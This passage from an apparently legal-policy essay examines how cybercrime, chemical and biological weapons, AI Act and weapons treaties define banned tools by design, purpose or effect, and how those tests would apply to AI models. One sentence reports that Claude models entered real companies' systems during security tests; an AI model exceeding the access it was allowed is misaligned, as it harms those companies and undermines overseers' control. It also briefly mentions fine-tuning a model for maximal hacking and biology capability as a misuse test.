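Unlike export controls, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, requires states to create a crime. Article 6 covers making, selling, importing, distributing or possessing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" to commit offences such as illegal access to a computer. The person must intend the tool to be used for such an offence.

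The Council of Europe's explanatory report records a long debate about this wording. Some drafters wanted to cover only tools designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could rarely have proved that. The drafters also rejected covering every tool and relying on the owner's intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Article 6 also exempts authorised testing and the protection of a computer system.

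Germany's version, in force since 2007, left out the word "primarily" and punished preparing certain computer crimes with programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. The government first said the law covered a program even if crime was only one of its objective purposes. A parliamentary committee then insisted on the Convention's narrower meaning. A manager at a security company and a computer science professor challenged the law in court. The professor gave students security tools, such as the network scanner nmap, and knew that a few students had misused tools like these.

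In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's constitutional court declined to take up the complaints because it did not think the law threatened this work. The law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing these crimes, and that intention must be objectively evident. It is not enough for the program to be suitable for crime, or even specifically suitable. Security testers may also obtain programs that were made for crime to test a system with the permission of whoever controls it.

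The ruling gave researchers a reasonable answer, but only after almost two years of uncertainty. The Register (2009) complained a few weeks later that the law had frightened legitimate researchers without reducing the spread of hacking tools.

Other states have narrowed Article 6 through reservations, which the treaty allows for most of the article. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Convention on Cybercrime*, shows that Argentina refused to criminalise possession because its law doesn't traditionally punish preparatory acts. Andorra opted out of the rules on possession and on obtaining tools for use. Azerbaijan generally treats such conduct as a crime only if it causes serious harm. The United States reserved the right not to apply the provisions on devices to tools designed mainly for damaging or altering data, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property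 agency. Article 6 therefore prohibits different conduct in different countries, although the Convention was meant to bring national laws closer together.

### One ability for attack and defence

An AI model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43 of them. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, which can be the first step towards an exploit. Bratus and colleagues made a similar point in 2014 about programs that generate exploits automatically, which defenders can use to work out which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first.

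Recent AI texts mostly separate attack from defence by adding a condition to the ability. California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the damage reaches the Act's limits. This excludes ordinary security testing, but also seems to exclude a criminal who supervises the model throughout an attack. The EU's code of practice refers to large-scale, sophisticated attacks and mentions automated discovery of flaws as one way a model could enable them. Defenders want automated discovery too, so this would be a poor definition for a ban, though it is a tolerable reason to assess a model.

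Press accounts of the hacking trait in S. 5493 mention no exemption for authorised testing. Penetration testers get around restrictions with permission, so without an exemption the trait would cover capable defensive models as well as offensive ones.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "High" threshold for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model can meet it by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The threshold depends on how capable the model is, regardless of who will use it. Meeting it triggers safeguards, but the company can still offer the model to defenders.

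Companies have made the distinction mainly by choosing who can use their models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. The company said it hadn't trained the model specifically to exploit flaws, and that the ability had come with general improvements in programming and reasoning. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well. During security tests, for example, Claude models entered real companies' systems.

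### What carries over to a general-purpose model

The table applies the older rules to four cases. The entries for AI are inferences from the wording.

| Case | US draft, 2015 | US rule, 2021 | Budapest Convention, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished explanation of an exploit, sent to a foreign vendor so it can fix the flaw | Could need a licence | Exempt | No criminal intent, so no offence |
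| Commercial penetration-testing tool | Licence required, except for Canada | No licence for most destinations | Outside if designed mainly for authorised testing |
| General-purpose AI model that can write exploits | Probably outside, because not "specially designed" for it | Same | Outside, because not designed "primarily" for crime |
| Agent software built to direct attacks | Probably covered | Probably covered, with the same exemptions | Covered only if designed mainly for crime and intended for it |

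Both "specially designed" and "primarily" depend on what a product was made for, so they work poorly for an ability that nobody set out to create. They would still cover a product like WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised to criminals in 2023, and they could cover an agent program that equips an ordinary model for attacks. But a law that relied on them would not cover the most capable hacking models if those models were also good at everything else.

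Removing the design requirement would instead make the law too broad. The Wassenaar states protected researchers by controlling the tools that generate exploits rather than the exploits themselves. An AI model that writes exploits is such a tool, so a law covering anything able to generate intrusion software would cover nearly every good programming model. The narrower phrase "command and control" doesn't prevent this, because the rules also cover generation.

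The distinction between intrusion software and the tools that direct it also doesn't work for AI agents, which can be both. The American regulator controls the tools but not the intrusion software, and it treats a program that is both as intrusion software. An agent designed to break into a machine, install itself there and attack others might therefore not be controlled, although it is more worrying than a console that needs a human operator.

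Export rules also don't cover the usual ways of distributing AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat running penetration-testing software on an American server for a foreign client as an export. By the same reasoning, a company could let foreign customers use a hosted model without exporting the model. Published software is exempt too, and that exemption would probably cover an open-weight model. A law on AI hacking would have to regulate access and release directly.

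The exemption for named activities carries over much better, provided the law regulates what people do with a model. A provider could let a software company use a model to find and repair flaws in its own products while refusing the same help to someone who can't show permission to test the target. The American rule's condition about the owner's authorization is especially useful because it distinguishes a penetration test from a criminal intrusion even when every command is the same. A provider can also partly check authorization, for example by asking a customer to place a specified file on the server to be tested.

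The Budapest Convention's treatment of authorised testing also carries over, but its requirement of criminal intent would exclude most AI developers. A company that releases a powerful model knowing that some customers will misuse it doesn't normally intend their crimes. The Cybercrime Convention Committee, which governs the treaty, is still working out how it applies to AI. Its *Working group on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a study of offences committed using AI systems, with options for further action such as guidance notes.

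Exempting named activities can work for a control on transfers, but not for a ban on an ability. A bug report goes to one recipient for one purpose, so the law can exempt that transfer and still control others. But a developer can't build a model that works only for vulnerability disclosure. If a law banned possession of any model that can exploit serious flaws, it could protect defenders only by letting approved organisations hold one, and it would have to define who qualifies and what they may do with it.

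## Purpose tests: the chemical and biological weapons conventions

The diplomats who banned chemical and biological weapons also had to separate good uses from bad ones. Factories make plastics from gases that armies have used to kill, and vaccine makers grow the same germs that a weapons programme would. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) therefore forbid everything in a very broad class unless its holder has a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

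### How the treaties word the test

The chemical treaty starts with a capability definition. The text published by OPCW, the organisation that administers the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as one that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to humans or animals by acting on life processes. This definition is much too broad, because it covers bleach and, at a high enough dose, most medicines.

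Article II then narrows the class by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
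- military purposes that don't use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The condition about types and quantities matters because inspectors can't observe intentions directly. If a company says it keeps a poison to make pesticide, inspectors can compare its stock with its pesticide sales. If the stock is a hundred times larger than those sales require, they don't have to prove what the company intended.

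Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention words its purpose test differently, forbidding states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government with a large stock of anthrax therefore needs a peaceful purpose that justifies the stock, and saying that it means no harm isn't enough. The article separately forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

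### Chlorine in a waterworks and in a bomb

Under the test, chlorine can be lawful or unlawful depending on its intended purpose. Water companies disinfect drinking water with it, and chemical companies use it to make PVC. In April 1915, German troops released about 150 tonnes of it near Ypres in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Chlorine is not among the chemicals the treaty lists for inspection, so its legal status depends entirely on the general purpose criterion.

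Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a waterworks may keep a few months' supply of chlorine gas, although the gas could kill many people nearby. If the army takes one cylinder to drop on a village, that cylinder becomes a chemical weapon before anyone drops it, because its intended purpose has changed. If the waterworks builds up a 500-year supply, the stock counts as a chemical weapon because the quantity is inconsistent with treating water, whatever the manager says about its purpose. A shell specifically designed to spread the gas is a chemical weapon even when empty, because the convention's definition covers chemicals and munitions "together or separately".

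Something like the army example happened in Syria. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds in 2021 to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib in 2018. A treaty that banned only chemicals with no civilian use would not have covered this attack.

### Agents that nobody has invented yet

The criterion doesn't name substances, so it covers new ones. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the treaty's lists at the time, but it was already a chemical weapon under the treaty. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the same reasoning to pathogens designed by AI, which the biological treaty covers because it depends on purpose rather than technology.

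However, the treaty's definition of a weapon covers the pathogen but not the model that designed it, because a model is neither a pathogen nor a toxin, and a general-purpose model isn't equipment designed to use one. States that wanted to ban the model would need another legal text.

A definition can also cover future inventions by referring to their effects. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb and other listed weapons (quoted in a UN legal note). Applying this definition requires an estimate of how destructive a new weapon is. The general purpose criterion requires no such estimate, since even a small amount of poison is a weapon if its holder intends to use it as one.

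Broad wording doesn't guarantee control, though. The drafters of both treaties meant them to be comprehensive, but the Arms Control Association's *Lost in the Gap* warns that they may fail to prevent weapons made from toxins and bioregulators (substances that regulate the body's processes).

### Chemicals for the police

The exception for law enforcement has caused one of the longest disputes about the chemical treaty. The treaty defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but Article I forbids using them "as a method of warfare" (text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre). The treaty therefore allows police to use the same tear gas on rioters at home that it forbids soldiers to use on an enemy.

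The treaty is less clear about whether police may use anything stronger. It permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" suggests that law enforcement is the wider category. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs.

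In December 2021 the treaty's members voted 85 to 10 that aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. Supporters argued that nobody can control the dose each person inhales, so a drug meant to knock people out will kill some of them. They also worried that a state could develop such weapons for its police and then have them ready for war. Opponents, including Russia, replied that the decision added a restriction that isn't in the treaty and bypassed the amendment procedure.

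The hostage deaths from gas in the 2002 Moscow theater siege strongly support the argument about dosage. The legal objection also has some force, because the negotiators could have limited the law enforcement exception to riot control agents and didn't. An AI law with an unexplained exception for "law enforcement" or "national security" would invite the same dispute, probably after an agency had already built the system.

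### Defensive research that resembles offence

The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work, which sometimes involves making what an attacker would make. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said all of this work was defensive and lawful.

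Defenders of such research argue that a vaccine or detector tested only against familiar threats may fail against a new one. They could also point to the small scale of the work. Critics replied that the treaty's ban on delivery devices has no exception for protective purposes, so the bomblet was unlawful. Their conclusion depends on whether a copy built for testing is "designed" for hostile purposes, which the treaty doesn't settle.

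The critics' other argument, which is harder to answer, is that foreign governments can't see a secret programme's purpose and may start their own in response. The Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme behind a civilian biotechnology organisation, and the treaty has no inspectorate that could have checked it. Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose for germs than for chemicals, because a small sample of germs can be grown into a large stock. An exemption for defensive work is therefore much safer if it requires some openness, such as reporting the work to an outside body.

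### When the test becomes a crime

The two treaties bind states, which then write their own criminal laws. *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains a proposal to make individuals criminally liable under international law. An American case shows what can go wrong when a criminal statute copies a treaty's definition.

In Bond v. United States (2014), a woman spread two toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged the woman under the federal chemical weapons statute, which closely follows Article II. Read literally, the statute applied, since the chemicals were toxic and her purpose wasn't peaceful. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because it would have turned a law about war and terrorism into a general law against poisoning.

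A purpose test for AI could be just as over-inclusive. A statute that banned any AI system held for a harmful purpose would cover a teenager who adapted a chatbot to insult a classmate. The drafter would have to add a minimum level of harm, such as the casualty threshold in California's SB 53.

### Why a general-purpose model passes the test

The developer of a general-purpose model would easily pass the chemical treaty's purpose test, because it trains the model to sell to programmers, students and hospitals. If anyone has a weapons purpose, it is probably one user among millions, who may have formed the plan only after training ended. A test of the developer's purpose would therefore miss most developers, as the Budapest Convention's intent requirement does. If the test applied to the user's purpose instead, it would ban a use of the model but leave the model itself lawful.

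Inspectors also can't infer a hostile purpose from an oversized stock of a model, because the same file can answer one question or a billion and is easy to copy. They could ask whether a model has abilities it doesn't need for its stated purpose. A hotel-booking assistant, for example, doesn't need the ability to plan a biological attack. But many such assistants run on general-purpose models, so this test would catch many harmless products.

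Drafters might also treat training data as evidence of purpose. Data is strong evidence when nobody has a lawful reason to train on it, as with child abuse images, but there is usually a lawful reason to train on biological data. Leaving data out may be better evidence of a peaceful purpose. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. However, a general-purpose model may acquire dangerous knowledge from ordinary scientific text that nobody would think of excluding.

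Fine-tuning for a harmful task is stronger evidence of purpose, because someone has to choose the task, but the purpose can still be defensive, as it can in biological research. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what attackers could do with it after release. A ban on harmful fine-tuning would need an exception for this kind of testing, preferably one that required the developer to secure the altered model and report the results.

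Missing safeguards are evidence of carelessness more than of purpose. A law can still punish a company for releasing a model without them, which is much easier to prove than hostile intent. The weakness of such a law is that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after its release.

Customer checks come closest to the original criterion because they are based on the recipient's purpose. A provider could ask a laboratory to show what it works on before giving it access to a less restricted model. This would not stop a dishonest employee of a real laboratory, and it can't work for a model that anyone can download.

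### Purpose and effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Effect is an alternative to purpose, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion. If a lender's chatbot learned by itself to frighten elderly customers into ruinous loans, the lender could breach the ban without having planned this.

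The disadvantage for companies is that they may not know a system's effect until people have used it. The condition about significant harm limits this risk, but neither "materially" nor "significant" has a numerical threshold.

Another ban in Article 5 is closer to the weapons treaties. It forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software might be lawful when a doctor uses it to treat an employee but unlawful when a manager uses it to find out which employees are angry. This works because the law regulates particular deployments of the software, and someone can check where each one is and who receives the results.

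The Act also makes purpose easier to prove by defining a system's "intended purpose" partly through the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, which a court can read without guessing what anyone was thinking. But a provider can write innocent instructions for a harmful product, so a ban that relied only on the stated purpose would be easy to evade.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

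The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a way around this problem by inserting two more bans into Article 5. The bans became applicable on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

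A provider may not put such a system on the market if making the material is its intended purpose. The ban also applies if the system both lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can produce the material as "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority) breaches the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

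The second route covers general-purpose models, which the purpose test in the weapons treaties would miss. It also avoids banning the ability itself, since the regulation's preamble states that providers may still develop the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. Providers break the law if users can repeatedly get the forbidden material from a system they release and they have done too little to prevent it. The word "reproducible" should protect a company from liability for one freak result.

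The wording still leaves a provider unsure how good its safeguards must be. Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99% of attempts might satisfy the preamble but not Article 5. The regulation also doesn't specify how much work makes a modification "significant", which matters most for open-weight models.

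The preamble allows red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) under the child abuse ban, but only where national law has a defence for people who handle child abuse material legitimately. Testers' protection may therefore vary by country. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a system reaches the market, so this mainly affects later tests.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the European Commission's original proposal contained neither ban. The Council and the European Parliament added their own versions in March 2026, and the final text is more detailed than either. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, complained that legislators had rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's process for reviewing prohibitions. The haste may explain why the text leaves some points unresolved, but it is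 still more useful to a drafter than most red-line proposals because it states what a provider must do to comply.

### The British offences

The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also a crime to possess or supply such a thing, which can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by July 2026.

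The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets people who optimise existing models to produce abuse images, for example by training them on such images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, had found a webpage with links to models for generating images of 128 named victims.

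The statute has no exception for AI developers, though. An ordinary developer is protected because it didn't make its model "for use for" this purpose. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), Baroness Kidron complained that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for abuse images. But the Act doesn't contain the word "exclusively", so it would probably cover a model adapted to make both abuse images and legal pornography.

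The EU text covers the bill's larger gap. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones objected that the bill "remains silent on general-purpose models" that users can manipulate into producing the same images. Kidron proposed an amendment requiring online services to assess this risk, but the Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121. The minister, Lord Hanson, argued that it would duplicate existing regulation and create legal uncertainty, and offered a separate amendment on chatbots. Kidron replied that officials couldn't confirm that Hanson's amendment would cover generative models.

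The exemptions are also narrower than in the weapons treaties. The Act protects intelligence officers, staff of the regulator Ofcom and people who investigate crime, and a separate defence covers testing by people whom a minister has authorised. An independent researcher without authorisation could be guilty even if the research was purely protective, a purpose the biological treaty allows. This makes it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher, but useful testing has to wait for permission.

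Another offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, covers tools for making fake intimate images. The prosecution has to show that "a reasonable person" would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use, but doesn't have to prove what the defendant privately intended. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. In October the Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

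| Text | How it establishes purpose | General-purpose models | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Intention, checked against types and quantities | Not covered as weapons | None |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material | Provider's intended purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible result | Covered if safeguards are inadequate | Adequate ones keep a system lawful if it isn't intended for the material |
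| UK offence on abuse-image generators | Made or adapted "for use for" creating the images | Probably outside unless someone adapts them | No separate defence |
| UK offence on intimate-image generators | What a reasonable person would conclude | Possible, depending on the circumstances | "All reasonable steps" is a defence |

### Extending these tests to weapons

Under the image laws, investigators can usually recognise an abuse image as illegal by looking at it, whoever asked for it. A law on biological or chemical weapons would lack this advantage, because investigators can't tell whether advice on growing a virus is illegal from the text alone.

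Intimate images of adults are closer to the weapons case because their legality depends on consent, which isn't visible in the picture. According to the preamble to the EU regulation, providers of tools for such images should therefore have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A comparable weapons law could require customer checks for certain kinds of help.

The EU approach would also miss a dangerous model that a company kept in its laboratory, because the bans apply only when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, or when somebody uses it for the forbidden purpose.

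## Design and effect tests: mines, lasers, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons

Several weapons treaties define a weapon by how it works or by the damage it does, whatever its owner intends to do with it. An army therefore can't keep a banned landmine by explaining that it only wants to protect a border. Inspectors have to judge the weapon's mechanism instead of the owner's motives, but manufacturers can change the mechanism.

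### Mines and what sets them off

In 1996, states revised the landmine rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The new text defined an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. Armies wanted the word "primarily" because many of their anti-vehicle mines had anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to lift it, and they worried that these mines would otherwise count as antipersonnel. Critics objected that a government could use the word to keep a mine that killed both pedestrians and drivers, by saying that drivers were the main target.

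The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 dropped the word "primarily", so it bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" even if they also have another function. A separate sentence solves the armies' problem by providing that an anti-vehicle mine doesn't count as antipersonnel merely because it has an anti-handling device. The device must be part of the mine, attached or linked to it, or placed under it, and it must activate when someone tampers with the mine or otherwise intentionally disturbs it. The United States had wanted an exemption for systems that scatter small antipersonnel mines around anti-tank mines to protect them, but those small mines don't meet the definition of an anti-handling device.

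Replacing a vague word with an exception for one specific feature was a clear improvement, but the word "designed" is still ambiguous. Some anti-vehicle mines explode when a vehicle pushes over a thin rod, and a person walking through long grass can push it over too. Many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) think a mine is antipersonnel if a person can set it off by accident, whatever its maker calls it. A few governments, including Britain's, have replied that the convention doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines. The first reading protects civilians better and is based on what the mechanism does. The second has some support in the word "designed", if that refers to what the engineers intended to build.

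The convention also leaves out mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that the operator of such a mine decides whom it targets and when it explodes, while nobody controls when a victim-activated mine goes off. The American Claymore mine is lawful when a soldier fires it by hand, but adding a tripwire makes it a banned mine. An inspector who sees a Claymore without a tripwire can't rule out that someone will add one later.

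### Lasers made to blind

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has a narrower design test. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, as their only combat function or as one of several. Because it covers weapons with several functions, it avoids the loophole that the word "primarily" created for mines.

However, "specifically designed" excludes lasers that can blind people but were made for something else, such as some of those armies use to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical sights. The protocol explicitly excludes blindness as a side effect of legitimate military use, even when the laser is aimed at optical equipment. It protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, so it doesn't seem to ban a laser built to blind people only through their binoculars. It also doesn't ban dazzlers, which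 overwhelm a person's sight for a short time, because it defines blindness as an incurable loss of vision to worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200.

Two lasers of the time show how much the test depends on a maker's account of its product. A Chinese company had marketed a portable laser partly for injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers, and that marketing would be good evidence of a forbidden design. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to find and disable optical sights, a project the Pentagon cancelled in 1995. The laser could also blind a soldier looking through the sights. Its official purpose might still have kept it outside the ban, but nobody could have seen that legal difference by examining the two lasers alone.

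Human Rights Watch presents the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states can ban an emerging dual-use technology without harming its peaceful uses. States adopted the ban before anyone had used the weapon in war, and surgeons still operate on eyes with lasers. But the ban left other lasers legal largely because it was so narrow, and it didn't forbid developing or stockpiling the weapons. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons.

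### Cluster munitions and the five conditions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Some of these fail to explode and kill civilians years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) starts with a broad definition, which covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions for smoke, flares, electronic effects or air defence. It also excludes a weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

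- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if it doesn't explode

An inspector can check most of these conditions by opening the weapon. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell meets them because it releases two heavy submunitions that use sensors to search for vehicles. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors, but it releases ten canisters with four warheads each, so it has too many submunitions whether one counts the canisters or the warheads.

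Some governments had wanted to exempt weapons with a low failure rate, but the negotiators chose a list of physical features instead. The M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device, was supposed to fail only about 1% of the time. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a Norwegian-backed study found that about 10% of the M85s there had failed to explode. Failure rates depend on the ground, the weapon's age and how soldiers fire it, so good results on a test range are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in battle.

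The structure of the definition also determines who has to resolve doubts about a weapon. Under the laser protocol, an accuser has to show that the weapon was designed to blind. Under the cluster convention, a new munition that scatters small explosives is banned unless it meets every condition for exclusion, so its owner has to show that it does. Earlier drafts of the convention likewise left the main exclusion blank, and governments had to argue for the weapons they wanted to keep.

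The conditions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions describe the technology of 2008, which is a drawback. A mechanical safety device wouldn't count, even if it worked better than an electronic one. A broad ban can also put off the states it would affect most, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the convention.

### Damage to the environment

The 1977 convention on environmental modification (ENMOD) defines what it forbids mainly by effects. It came after the United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to make supply routes muddy. ENMOD bans the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes if they have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member state. Because it doesn't list techniques, it would also cover ones nobody has invented yet, such as a method of steering hurricanes.

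The treaty itself doesn't define the three adjectives. The negotiating committee put their meanings in separate "understandings", which it sent to the UN General Assembly with the treaty:

| Word | Meaning in the understandings |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or approximately a season |
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

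Because the treaty says "or", one of these effects is enough. If an army flooded 500 square kilometres for a week, the effect would be widespread although it didn't last long. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from the same year, forbids methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. The damage has to meet all three conditions, and many of the negotiators understood "long-term" to mean decades, so the same flood would almost certainly fall outside that ban. The ENMOD understandings state that they don't apply to similar words in other treaties, which prevents a court from using them to interpret the Protocol.

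The understandings gave rough values to two of the words, but "severe" remains a matter of judgment. Türkiye declared that all three terms needed clearer definitions and that it would interpret them itself until then. Some states also objected to having any threshold, because it could seem to permit smaller attacks. A more basic weakness of an effect test is that nobody can be sure whether an attack meets it until the damage has happened. The accuser then has to prove the size of the damage and its cause, which is especially hard with weather. The casualty thresholds in AI laws have much the same weakness.

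### Defining an autonomous weapon

States are now trying to define a weapon by what its software can do. They have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and on 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted by consensus a report containing a "characterization" of these weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the characterization from paragraph 25 of the report. It covers one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" if the whole is "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it, with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system.

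The wording had changed several times. In July 2024 the draft covered a weapon system that "after activation, can select and engage a target" without further intervention, according to comments by the campaign group Article 36 (2024). A December 2025 version, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), added "identify" and required the weapons and other components to be "functionally integrated".

| Text | What the system can do | Human involvement that would exclude it |
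|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Select and engage targets | Further intervention by an operator after activation |
| ICRC | Select and engage one or more targets | Human intervention |
| December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS) | Identify, select and engage a target | Intervention by a human operator in these tasks |
| September 2026 report | Identify, select and lethally engage a target | Intervention by a human operating the system |

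The final version replaced "functional integration" with "operating together". The group's chair thought the new phrase meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the two mean the same thing. A military weather station may help a missile battery that can fire without it, so the two aren't functionally integrated, but they could still be said to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and any of several weapons fire, so the combination that counts as the autonomous weapon can change from one attack to the next.

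Sari adds that the word "capable" widens the definition further, since a component may be included just because it could contribute to choosing a target. By this reasoning, a general-purpose AI model that analyses images at a headquarters could become part of a weapon system when somebody connects it to armed drones.

The group chose the word "capable" deliberately. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair put on record before the adoption that the definition doesn't depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it do so. This settles cases that a design test would leave open. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since 1980, mainly shoots down missiles. It can do so without an operator's input during the engagement, and it could presumably kill a pilot. Paragraph 25 probably covers it, though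 a test of primary function might not.

This breadth is acceptable because the report doesn't ban everything it defines. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which supported the draft definition, the draft's prohibitions included using a system when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require. Phalanx could therefore count as an autonomous weapon and still be lawful.

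### Who selected the target

The hardest word to interpret in these definitions is "select". Suppose an officer tells a drone to destroy any enemy tank in a valley, and the drone finds one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the officer selected a category and the drone selected a member of it. If selection includes choosing the category, hardly any weapon selects targets by itself. If it means only finding the particular tank, the drone selects its target, but the definition ignores the officer's contribution. Sari therefore wants definitions to focus on how the operator and the machine divide the work.

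A second definition in the US directive avoids some of the problem. It says a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. But the word "intended" makes this a design test again. If a missile can choose targets but its maker intends it for targets that an operator has picked, it could fit both definitions.

The UN report also distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a category. The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they only choose a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system still counts as autonomous.

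An older American missile design, described by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, is a good test of this line. The missile would release six submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each would find and attack a vehicle without human intervention. The weapon would probably fall outside the UN definition if operators had picked that column of vehicles, but probably inside it if they had fired at an area where they expected to find some. The missile is identical in both cases, so an inspector would need the attack plan to tell them apart. Even the plan might not be enough, since the submunitions can't distinguish vehicles the operators had seen from any that arrived later.

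The third condition in the cluster convention requires each submunition to detect and engage a single target object. In 2008 the ability to find a target helped make a weapon acceptable because it reduced the number of explosives scattered over an area, but in the autonomous weapons talks it is the reason for concern. A list of approved technical features can therefore legally protect something that later drafters want to restrict.

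### The argument over human control

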